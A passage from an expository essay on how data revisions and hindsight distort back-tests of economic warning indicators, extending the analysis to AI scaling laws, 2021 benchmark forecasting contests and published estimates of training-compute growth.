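| 1947 Q1 | 306.4 | 306.4 | 306.4 | 1,481.7 | 1,570.5 |
| 1965 Q3 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,050.7 | 3,214.1 |
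| 1965 Q4 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,123.6 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966 Q1 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,201.1 | 3,372.3 |

Each row shows the successive estimates of one figure. The first estimate for the third quarter of 1965 was 609.1, and by February 1966 it had risen to 613.0. The much larger numbers on the right come mainly from changes in the base year, the year whose prices statisticians use to value output. Distant vintages can therefore be compared by the growth rates within each one, but not by their levels.

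Each column contains the data available to an economist on that date. The two newest figures in the February 1966 column were 613.0 and 621.7, which imply annualised growth of 5.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 1965. The May 1966 column gives 7.6 percent for the same quarter, and the two columns from 2003 and 2004 give about 10 percent.

The diagonal that starts at 609.1 and continues through 621.7 and 633.8 contains the first release for each quarter. It is useful for studying how good first estimates are, but it can mislead as a time series. Growth from 609.1 to 621.7 is 8.5 percent a year, but nobody in February 1966 would have calculated that rate, because the earlier figure had by then changed to 613.0. A rule that gives a signal when growth in the fourth quarter of 1965 exceeds 7 percent would do so in February on the diagonal, but readers at the time would not have seen the signal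 until the May vintage. Calculating growth within each column before picking out the first estimate for each quarter avoids this error.

Later revisions can also reverse earlier ones. Growth in the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2 percent in the first vintage to include it, 9.6 percent in some vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9 percent in those from the early 2000s. A researcher who treated the 9.6 percent figure as final would have thought the first estimate far too low, although it was close to the figure economists used two decades later.

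### Published results on other vintages

Croushore and Stark next repeated four well-known studies using the data available at different dates, to see whether the vintage affected what economists had concluded about the economy.

The results of Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1990 study held up across different vintages of the data. They had measured how output moves with prices, consumption and money over the business cycle, after removing long-term trends. In their paper, the correlation between output and the price level in the same quarter was −0.55. It was −0.56 in Croushore and Stark's February 1990 vintage, −0.48 in the 1994 vintage and −0.66 in the 1998 vintage. In every version, prices tended to be below trend when output was above trend. Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson's method for separating permanent from temporary movements in output also gave similar results on data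 from 1977, 1987 and 1997.

Robert Hall's 1978 study of consumer spending held up less well when the data were revised. Hall tested the theory that people base their spending on the income they expect over their lives. In its simplest form, the theory implies that once last quarter's spending is known, spending in earlier quarters doesn't help predict this quarter's. Hall tested three earlier quarters and found no significant evidence that they helped, with a p-value of 0.17. Croushore and Stark got the same p-value from the May 1977 vintage of the data. When they used the February 1998 vintage for the same quarters, the p-value fell to 0.02, which counts against the theory by the usual 5 percent standard. The result changed only after statisticians switched how they weighted prices in 1996. Hall had tested the theory properly on the data available, and no reader in 1978 could have found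 the later result.

The biggest change was in a 1989 study by Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah, which divided economic disturbances into demand shocks, with temporary effects on output, and supply shocks, with permanent ones. The estimated response of output or unemployment to a demand shock was sometimes five times as large with the 1998 vintage of the data as with the 1988 vintage. One important coefficient fell from 4.62 in the 1988 vintage to 2.45 in the 1993 vintage and 0.63 in the 1998 vintage. The underlying figures changed much less, and Croushore and Stark suspect that the method is too sensitive to small changes in its data. Testing a method on several vintages can therefore show that it is fragile, even when it doesn't matter what was known on a particular date.

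Revisions made much less difference to forecasts of output based on its own past values. Croushore and Stark forecast growth over the following year, starting in 1965, and compared the forecasts with the August 1999 data. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the original vintages and 2.40 points with the latest data. The later revisions did not help, perhaps because these simple forecasts were so inaccurate that the revisions hardly mattered. Over some five-year periods, however, the two errors differed by about 0.2 points.

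The choice of outcome data made more difference. When Croushore and Stark checked the original-vintage forecasts against the last figures before the next major overhaul of the accounts, the error rose from 2.38 to 2.80 points. The latest data should be closer to the truth, but a forecaster cannot reasonably be expected to predict changes in statisticians' definitions. Anyone testing a warning indicator also has to choose which outcome data to use, because the choice can affect whether and when an event appears to have occurred.

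Other researchers found that apparent predictors lost their value in real time. Jeffery Amato and Norman Swanson reported in 2001 that two measures of the money supply helped to predict output on revised data, but lost most of this ability on the data available at the time. Croushore found that surveys of consumer confidence did not help to forecast spending in real time and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

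### Policy rules that nobody could have followed

The same problem affects judgments about past policy. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for setting a central bank's interest rate:

Interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the terms are percentages, and the output gap is negative when the economy is producing less than it could. Taylor's rule matched the Federal Reserve's decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s quite closely, which made it attractive as a description of good policy and as a guide for the future.

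The distinction between real-time and quasi-real-time tests comes from Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden's work on the output gap. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Orphanides examined what the rule would have recommended with the information available when the decisions were made. He found that these recommendations differed considerably from those calculated with revised data. Croushore and Stark, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that the rule also fits the Federal Reserve's decisions much less closely when real-time data are used.

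Suppose, for example, that inflation is 4 percent and the central bank's staff estimate an output gap of −3 percent. The rule gives an interest rate of 5.5 percent, and the bank sets it there. Years later, the estimate of the gap is revised to −1 percent, for which the rule gives 6.5 percent. A historian using the revised data would conclude that the bank had set the rate one percentage point too low, although it had followed the rule exactly.

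The output gap is especially troublesome because the economy's potential output is an estimate, and estimates of a trend are least reliable for the most recent quarters. The first figure for a quarter's actual output also comes out about a month after the quarter ends, so a rule that needs this quarter's output depends on a number that does not exist yet.

Revisions do not always change what policymakers should have done. Agustín Maravall and David Pierce concluded in 1986 that American monetary policy would have been much the same with more accurate money supply figures, even though the revisions were large. Eric Ghysels, Norman Swanson and Myles Callan, however, concluded in 1998 that under a version of Taylor's rule that responds to industrial production, policy would have been significantly better if the Federal Reserve had waited for revised figures instead of reacting to the first release.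 For a warning indicator, though, each month spent waiting for better data shortens the lead time by a month.

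## 2001–2012: Why revised data change the dates of turning points

In May 2014 the US national accounts put output in the first quarter slightly above its level at the end of 2013. In August they put it well below. Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, print the successive estimates, in billions of dollars adjusted for inflation:

| Quarter described | Feb 2014 vintage | May 2014 vintage | Aug 2014 vintage |
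|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Q3 | 15,839.3 | 15,839.3 | 15,779.9 |
| 2013 Q4 | 15,965.6 | 15,942.3 | 15,916.2 |
| 2014 Q1 | – | 15,946.6 | 15,831.7 |

The May column implies that output grew at an annualised rate of 0.1 percent in the first quarter, while the August column implies that it fell at a rate of 2.1 percent. Based on this archive, a rule that gives a signal whenever output falls would have given one in August. Anyone applying the rule to the August figures or later ones will date the signal to the first quarter. The signal was a false alarm, because no recession followed.

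### Where revisions come from

Most revisions start with reports that arrive late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the U.S. national accounts, publishes its first estimate about a month after the quarter ends. About 25 percent of the components in that estimate are extrapolated from past trends. The share is 23 percent in the second estimate, a month later, and 13 percent in the third. Over the next three years, annual revisions bring in more complete sources.

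Statisticians also correct mistakes and recalculate seasonal adjustments. Every few years they change definitions or methods, which can alter a series back to its beginning, as the new price weights of 1996 did.

A figure that comes from a model can also change when the published data have not been revised. An economist who estimates a trend must refit it whenever a new observation arrives, and the new fit can move the trend in earlier quarters.

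Clements and Galvão cite a comparison of 18 rich countries in which estimates of quarterly growth moved by an average of 0.18 percentage points within five months and 0.40 points within three years. In most of these countries the upward and downward revisions roughly cancelled out. That helps in estimating average growth over a decade, but not in telling whether output fell last quarter.

### News and noise

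Readers can allow for some revisions before they happen. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguished two kinds of revision. A revision removes "noise" if the first estimate was the truth plus a measurement error, and adds "news" that nobody had when the figure came out if the first estimate was the best possible forecast from the reports received by then.

The standard test uses two regressions, where the revision is the later estimate minus the first:

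Revision = a + b × (first estimate) + error

Revision = a + c × (later estimate) + error

If revisions are pure news, b is zero, because a good forecaster has already used any information in the first estimate that would help predict the revision. If they are pure noise, c is zero, because measurement errors are unrelated to the true value. A b clearly different from zero is therefore evidence against news, and a c clearly different from zero is evidence against noise.

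Two hypothetical statistical agencies each have four equally likely results. The Noise Agency publishes raw measurements that are one point too high or too low. The News Agency publishes its best forecast, then learns something that moves the figure one point up or down.

| Noise: first | Noise: later | Revision | News: first | News: later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
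| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 5 | +1 |

For the Noise Agency, b is −0.5 and c is 0, so high first figures tend to be revised down and low ones tend to be revised up. For the News Agency, b is 0 and c is 0.5, so its first figures don't help predict how they will be revised.

A reader who knows the Noise Agency's habits can correct its figures on the day of release:

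Best estimate = usual growth + w × (first estimate − usual growth)

The weight w is the variance of true growth divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. Both variances are 1 here, so w is 0.5. Usual growth is 3 percent, so a first estimate of 5 is corrected to 4, halfway between the two. If the threshold for an alarm is 4.5, the correction prevents a false alarm. The News Agency's estimates can't be corrected this way. When it publishes a 4, the later figure will be 5 half the time, and a reader can only attach a range to the 4.

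*News or Noise?* found that when the first estimate showed no growth in American output, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 percent a year. It also found that the revisions were not predictable from what was known at the time, so they mostly reflected new information.

Other series behave differently. Clements and Galvão report tests on 25 American series for 1970 to 2007. Revisions looked like news in nine series and like noise in seven, and the tests did not clearly settle the other nine. They point out that "news" here only means that the revision could not be predicted from the first estimate, so another series might still help to predict it.

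For *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses*, Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy (2012) typed up old statistical bulletins for 26 countries, going back to 1962, and checked whether revisions averaged zero. In 16 countries, the average revision differed significantly from zero for at least one of four variables. Some of these results probably arose by chance, because there were several tests for each country. But chance should produce about as many negative averages as positive ones, and virtually all the significant ones were positive. Agencies seem to have underestimated growth and inflation at first, and a reader could have allowed for this.

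### The end-of-sample problem

Even if the first published figures were perfect, a change of trend would still be difficult to identify. Suppose a series has grown by 2 percent a quarter for years, and in quarter 11 it grows by 4 percent. An analyst estimates the trend for each quarter by averaging growth in that quarter, the two before it and the two after it. At the end of the series, the later figures do not exist yet, so the analyst averages the ones that are available.

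For quarter 11, that means averaging quarters 9, 10 and 11, which gives (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, or 2.67 percent. What happens to this estimate depends on what comes next:

| Data available through | Trend in quarter 11 if growth stays at 4% | Trend in quarter 11 if growth returns to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 11 | 2.67% | 2.67% |
| Quarter 12 | 3.00% | 2.50% |
| Quarter 13 | 3.20% | 2.40% |

The estimate moves by a quarter of a point or more in either direction, even though nobody has revised any growth figures. In quarter 11 the analyst has the same data in both cases and cannot tell a lasting change from one good quarter.

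A reading rule that signals sooner also risks more false alarms. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, the rule signals a change in quarter 11 whether or not the faster growth lasts. If growth returns to 2 percent, the finished trend never rises above 2.4 percent, so later readers can't see the false alarm in it. A threshold of 3 percent avoids the false alarm but delays the signal until quarter 12, when the average of the latest three quarters reaches 3.3 percent.

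The finished trend also makes the change look earlier than it was. If growth stays at 4 percent, the average for quarter 10 eventually includes quarters 11 and 12 and comes to 2.8 percent. A historian using the 2.5 percent threshold would find a signal in quarter 10, before growth had changed. Analysts can date a trend break in an AI capability index too early for the same reason.

More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. Economists often use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

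Σ (actual − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The left-hand sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the right-hand sum penalises bends. A larger λ gives a smoother trend. In the middle of a long series, the trend at each date is a weighted average of observations on both sides. Near the end, the weights change from one quarter to the next, and with the usual λ for quarterly output they take about three years to settle.

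### The output gap

Estimates of the output gap depend on a trend of this kind, the economy's potential output. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) used eight methods to estimate the US gap from 1966 to 1997. They compared real-time estimates with final ones based on data published in early 2000, and used a quasi-real-time series to separate the effect of data revisions from the effect of later observations.

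The results for four of the methods, in percentage points of output, were:

| Trend method | Typical final gap | Typical total revision | From later observations | From revised data | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.65 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Straight line with a bend in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |
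| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |

The two sources of error do not add up to the total because each figure is a kind of average and the errors sometimes offset each other. For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. Perfect output figures would have helped little. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, they would have reduced the typical error from 1.83 points to 1.60.

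Data revisions had their largest effect, typically 2.05 points, in a model with unstable coefficients. Even in that model, re-estimating the coefficients as the sample grew had a slightly larger effect of 2.09 points.

An estimate that was too low in one quarter was nearly always too low in the next, so waiting a few months did not help much. The errors were also larger near the peaks of the business cycle, just before recessions, when a warning would have been most useful. The Hodrick–Prescott estimates were too low by an average of 0.3 points over the whole period, but by 2.4 points around the peaks.

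The straight line with a bend did best partly because Orphanides and van Norden specified the date of the bend. American growth slowed after 1973, so they put the bend at the end of that year. But they included it only in estimates from 1977 onward, because they judged that an economist could not reasonably have introduced it any earlier. The slowdown therefore took about three years to become readable. Including the bend from 1974 would have relied on knowledge that economists did not have at the time.

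Two of the methods also used inflation, which tends to rise when output is above potential, but they were no more reliable than similar methods without it. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates, which drew on expert judgment, were also unreliable. For the 1980s and early 1990s, their typical revision was 2.84 points, larger than the typical output gap of 2.44 points.

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* objects that an inaccurate estimate can still be informative if it comes with a range that accurately reflects its uncertainty. The objection is fair, but the ranges were often too wide to be much use. For two of the models that Orphanides and van Norden tested, the 95 percent range included zero in nearly every quarter, even with the final data, so a policymaker could seldom tell whether the economy was above or below its potential. For two others,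 the calculated ranges were too narrow, and the estimates moved outside them far more often than they should have.

### Credit and asset-price booms

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banking regulators on the Basel Committee proposed a warning indicator with the same structure. It compares a country's ratio of private debt to GDP with its long-run trend. When the ratio is far above trend, regulators can require banks to hold more capital, a "countercyclical buffer" against later losses.

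Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, tested this indicator on 63 vintages of American data, dated 1995 to 2010. The published ratios barely differed from one vintage to the next, but revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Nearly all of these revisions came from the end-of-sample problem.

Because data revisions mattered so little, the paper could use the 2010 vintage to extend the test back to 1980. It counted a warning whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its values up to that date. The warning held up if the gap was still in the top tenth with the full data. With the smoothest of the Hodrick–Prescott trends, the indicator caught 91 percent of the quarters that later counted as excessive, but only 40 percent of its warnings held up. With the least smooth trend, only 15 percent held up.

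With the smoothest trend, 62 percent of warnings still held after another year of data, but many of these later proved false, so waiting a year would not have revealed all the false alarms.

Several methods gave false alarms between 2001 and 2003. At the end of 2001, the economy was only just coming out of a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that if regulators had responded to the alarms then by raising capital requirements by two percentage points, banks would have cut lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. However, Edge and Meisenzahl did not estimate the benefits of the extra capital, and under the Basel proposal, regulators were to use judgment instead of following the indicator automatically.

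What counts as a false alarm depends on how the early estimates are tested. Edge and Meisenzahl judged the early gap by how well it matched the final one, but a regulator wants to know whether a crisis is coming. An early estimate could be a poor guide to the final gap and still tend to be high before crises. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared indicators by their record before crises and preferred the credit gap. Both findings can be true. The record before crises is the better test of a warning if it uses only trends that regulators could have calculated at the time.

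Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken tried to meet that condition in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (2009). They calculated each quarter's trends from data up to that quarter. To imitate publication delays, they also lagged most series by one quarter and German property prices by four. One of the best of their 89 indicators was a credit gap averaged over 18 countries. It gave a signal in 82 percent of the quarters in the year and a half before a costly boom, and in 32 percent of other quarters. Its average lead was 5.5 quarters, but the test looked back only six quarters, so the lead could not have been much longer.

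The study still relied on some hindsight. Alessi and Detken used the latest vintage of the data, and they chose the threshold that worked best over the whole period because too few booms had happened for them to set it earlier. When they published the study in a journal in 2011, they changed "Real time" in the title to "Quasi real time".

Classifying the booms also required hindsight. A boom counted as costly if growth over the following three years fell a total of at least three percentage points below potential, so nobody could classify a boom until three years after it ended. Japan's boom of 1987–1989 missed the cut-off, but the paper counted it as costly anyway because of the "lost decade" that followed. That decision was sensible, but no analyst could have made it in 1992.

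The booms of 2005–2007 provided a cleaner test because their outcomes were still unknown when the thresholds were chosen. The global credit gap gave persistent warnings, but a similar gap for the money supply, which had also performed well in the earlier period, gave none. A policymaker following both would have seen conflicting signals.

### Dating a recession

Most data revisions don't affect the official dates of American recessions because the committee that sets the dates waits before announcing them. When the National Bureau of Economic Research announced the 2008 recession in December of that year, the evidence was already strong, and later figures strengthened it. Fernandez and colleagues describe a revision in the summer of 2011 that showed output had fallen much further than earlier estimates indicated.

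Formal rules can identify turning points faster. In 2008 the economists Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested two such rules on unrevised monthly figures for employment, industrial production, sales and income. Over about 30 years, both rules identified the official turning points without a false alarm. They saved much more time at the ends of recessions than at the beginnings, when a warning would be more useful.

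Simpler rules signal recessions sooner but give more false alarms. The Sahm rule gave one in 1976, and a rule based on a single quarter of falling output would have given another in 2014. In a 2011 survey of recession-dating methods, the economist James Hamilton argued that researchers should test their rules on earlier versions of the data and also publish their calls as events unfold. A public call shows that the researcher didn't adjust the rule after seeing the outcome.

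### Whether an indicator leads, and whether it would have warned anyone

An economist who asks whether rapid borrowing tends to precede banking crises should still use the latest data, to measure both as accurately as possible. With first estimates, the measured strength of that relationship would partly reflect the quality of the early statistics. Edge and Meisenzahl accept that the best estimate of a trend uses all the available data.

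Some series also change too little after publication to justify compiling vintages. Orphanides and van Norden used a single vintage of consumer prices throughout their study because statisticians seldom revise them the way they revise output. A quasi-real-time test is usually enough for such a series, provided that it uses only data published by each date and re-estimates any trend at each step.

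An indicator leads if A, the period in which the latest data show the signal, comes before E, the event. It would have warned somebody only if R, the date on which the rule gave a signal using the data then available, also comes before E. An indicator can therefore lead reliably without ever giving a usable warning, as the American leading index did in the recession that began in 1973.

The output gap is another example. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found that many final estimates of the gap were useful for predicting inflation, but estimates made at the time were not nearly as useful. Fernandez and colleagues report that the British pound's exchange rate was predictable over short periods with revised data, but not with the data available to traders at the time.

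An indicator that leads turning points in the latest data but would not have warned anyone at the time may still become useful with better early data or a better rule for interpreting it. If it does not lead even in the latest data, publishing it faster is unlikely to help.

One way to improve the rule is to fit it to the kind of figures its users will have. Most forecasters fit a model to old figures that have been revised many times, then apply it to new figures that have not been revised. Clements and Galvão quote a comparison of this practice to building a cider press and putting oranges in it. In the example of the two agencies, suppose a forecaster learns from revised data that some outcome moves one for one with true growth. Given a first estimate of 5 from the Noise Agency, the forecaster predicts 5. A forecaster who had compared the outcome with first estimates would have found that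 it moves only half as much as those estimates do, and would correctly predict 4.

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, forecast American output from employment, production and sales figures. They fitted their model to the figures available at the time for each past quarter, without later revisions. Its forecasts were at least as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts. When they fitted the same model in the conventional way, using the latest revised figures for past quarters, its forecasts were less accurate.

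## 2017–2026: Scaling results and training-compute estimates as published and as revised

When developers train AI models with more data and computation, the models' errors fall along smooth curves that researchers call scaling laws. These laws are now a common explanation for the progress of language models. To test whether readers of the early papers could have foreseen that progress, we can check the papers and some forecasts written at the time, since both are dated.

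### The first broad measurement

In December 2017 nine researchers at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, published the widest set of measurements up to then. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, image classification, speech recognition and language modelling, which means predicting the next word or character in a text. They divided each training set into samples, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model at each size. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

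Error = α × (amount of training data)^β

The exponent β is negative, and its size determines how quickly errors fall. For models that predict words it was about −0.066, so ten times as much data reduced the error by 14 percent. Halving the error would have taken about 39,000 times as much data. For image classification, with the same kind of error measure, β was −0.35, and seven times as much data was enough to halve the error.

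A reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that language was the least promising of these fields. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". They thought the gains could be immense if someone made the curve steeper, but none of the model designs they tried did so. Their curves also did not show how low the error had to fall before a model could do a task such as solving a maths problem.

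The ends of the curves were the hardest part to interpret. Beyond a certain amount of data, the language models did worse than the power law predicted. Hestness and colleagues suspected poor settings rather than a breakdown of the law, and found that adjusting the settings usually closed much of the gap.

Two years after the paper was published, Rosenfeld and colleagues called its power laws "strikingly consistent" in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) and listed three other studies that had found similar ones. But they complained that none of this work let anyone predict how well a particular model would perform, or how much a larger model would help. Experts in the field could therefore see the regularity but did not yet have a way to forecast with it.

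A historian can date the first sign much earlier. Hestness and colleagues did so when they reread a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, whose results on a billion words of text "appear to show power-law scaling". They also cited a 2017 study of images that found improvement with more data but described the curve as logarithmic. Hindsight makes such early papers easy to pick out, as it did the "bomb plot" message after Pearl Harbor.

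### The 2020 law and its correction

The evidence became much clearer in 2020. In January, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that error in predicting text fell smoothly with increases in model size and computation as well as data. In May, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. A reader could now connect lower prediction error with useful abilities.

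Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that, with 100 times the computation, a model should be about 29 times larger but trained on only 3.5 times as much data. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow about tenfold. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla used about the same total computation as Gopher and beat it on most tests.

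Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. They used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and distorted the comparison between model size and data.

This correction changed the advice on how to use computation, but not the prediction that more of it would reduce errors. A back-test of forecasts from 2020 should therefore use Kaplan's formula, even though Hoffmann's is better. The correction also made a model's size a poorer guide to its training compute, since developers could now use the same computation to train a smaller model.

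### What forecasters expected in 2021

Written forecasts are better evidence than papers of what people expected to happen next. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

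When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the result was 50.3 percent. The score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was also higher than forecast, at about 68 percent rather than 57.1 percent. Progress in recognising images altered to fool the model was somewhat slower than expected.

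The forecasters had predicted 52 percent on MATH for June 2025, and in 2021 Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised they expected so much. AI reached almost that score three years early. Steinhardt also recalled that at least one person had called the benchmark pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

The record score came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the forecasts came due. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The size of the miss is therefore weaker evidence about the forecasters than it seems, although the direction of progress was clear within a day.

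Some of the error may have come from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions. But one forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from the group Samotsvety, which faced no such limit. Samotsvety put a score of 50.3 percent at about the 75th percentile of its range for 2026, so it must have considered the same score very unlikely in 2022.

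Two of the four results in the contest fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and the benchmarks unrelated, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5 percent. But better language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the misses are weaker evidence that the ranges were inaccurate than two independent misses would be.

Some information relevant to the forecasts did not exist in 2021. According to a comment on Steinhardt's post, the only MATH results available to the forecasters came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which had used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working. Google researchers published that technique in January 2022, after the contest had closed to entries. Scaling laws were available, but they predicted errors on text, and there was no reliable way to convert those into a MATH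 score.

Other information was available but hard to weigh. The same commenter noted that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of its release. In August 2021, a forecaster could have used that precedent to justify a much wider range. The commenter suggested that the chance of a MATH score of 80 percent should have been put above 5 percent, but admitted this was hindsight. The evidence then seems to have supported a wide range, but not a central forecast anywhere near 50 percent.

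### When different readers saw the MATH result

Not all forecasters responded to Minerva's result immediately. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares forecasts from a separate tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records, predicted the best MATH score in 2024. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55 percent, though Minerva had already reached 50.3 percent. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had not taken Minerva into account, perhaps because they had run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the final round.

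In July 2022, when he already knew Minerva's score, Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023. The actual result was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution. The public record of the first missed forecast probably helped, since he could see how quickly the score had risen in a year.

Some insiders learned of results much earlier. A participant in both contests said they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public".

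### Four estimates of growth in compute

Training compute measures part of what goes into a model, not what the model can do. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of 15 systems from 2012 onward. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. This became one of the best-known figures about AI progress, and researchers were still using it to project training costs in early 2022.

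In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and argued that growth in training computation had stalled after OpenAI's article came out. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times as much computation as the largest of 2017, for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. If computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had reported, it would have increased about 550 times between the two.

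In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems dating back to 1952. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute had doubled about every ten months.

To compare these rates, divide 36 months by the doubling time and raise 2 to that power:

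| Published | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, *AI and Compute* | 3.4 months | about 1,500 times |
| 2021, Lyzhov | more than 24 months | less than 3 times |
| 2022, Sevilla and colleagues, all models | about 6 months | 64 times |
| 2022, Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | about 10 months | about 12 times |

Epoch AI, founded by several of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or 64 to 125 over three years. The six-month figure has therefore held up much better than the two before it.

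### How the choice of models changed the rate

The larger sample in Sevilla and colleagues' study explains little of the difference between their doubling time of six months and OpenAI's 3.4. They tested this by restricting their data to the period OpenAI had covered, from the image classifier AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. Their 31 systems from those years gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result, which was based on half as many systems.

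Their doubling times for other periods and groups, in months, were:

| Period | All models | Ordinary models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from Sept 2015) |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

Growth looks slower over the whole period than in either half because the trend line drops between the halves. The first half's line ends at 10²¹ operations, and the second half's line starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A single line fitted through both halves spans this drop, so it is flatter. The mix of models probably caused the drop, since developers did not cut their training runs to a twentieth in December 2017. All seven of the giant systems in the first half came in its last 27 months, which pulled the end of that line upward.

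Sevilla and colleagues favour the explanation that OpenAI had unknowingly mixed two trends. The alternative is that a single trend slowed after 2017. Their data cannot fully settle which is right. Even the ordinary models show a fivefold drop between the two lines, so separating out the giant models does not remove the whole discrepancy.

The early estimate of a 3.7-month doubling time was also much less certain than it looked. Its 95 percent range for the period up to 2017 was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which means growth by a factor of 56 to 7,400 over three years. A careful reader in 2018 could have known that growth was fast, but could not have ruled out a six-month doubling time.

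The trend in giant models could be identified only well after it began. In the 2022 data it starts with AlphaGo in late 2015, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that earlier analyses could not have told the two trends apart. Their own method relied on hindsight. They chose the giant models by looking at a chart, then set a numerical cut-off to match. To apply the cut-off, they compared each system with others published within two years of it, so an analyst in 2015 would have needed data from 2017 to classify AlphaGo. Other reasonable cut-offs gave similar growth rates but would not have removed the need for later data.

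Even the list of systems depended on later information. A system could qualify by having more than 1,000 citations, which usually takes years, so nobody in 2018 could have assembled the same sample of models from 2017. For systems from 2020 onward, the researchers had to rely more on their own judgment.

Epoch AI's *longest training run* counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when its developer published it. This rule is easier to apply on the day a model comes out because it requires no comparison with future models, though the ranking can still change when someone revises an estimate. The same analysis attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Epoch AI expects that source of growth to run out around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A growth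 rate that fits past data well may therefore soon stop applying.

### Estimating a single model

All these growth rates depend on estimates for individual models. If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of training text, measured in word fragments called tokens, an outsider can use a standard approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. If those details are secret, the alternative is to estimate from the hardware:

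Training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

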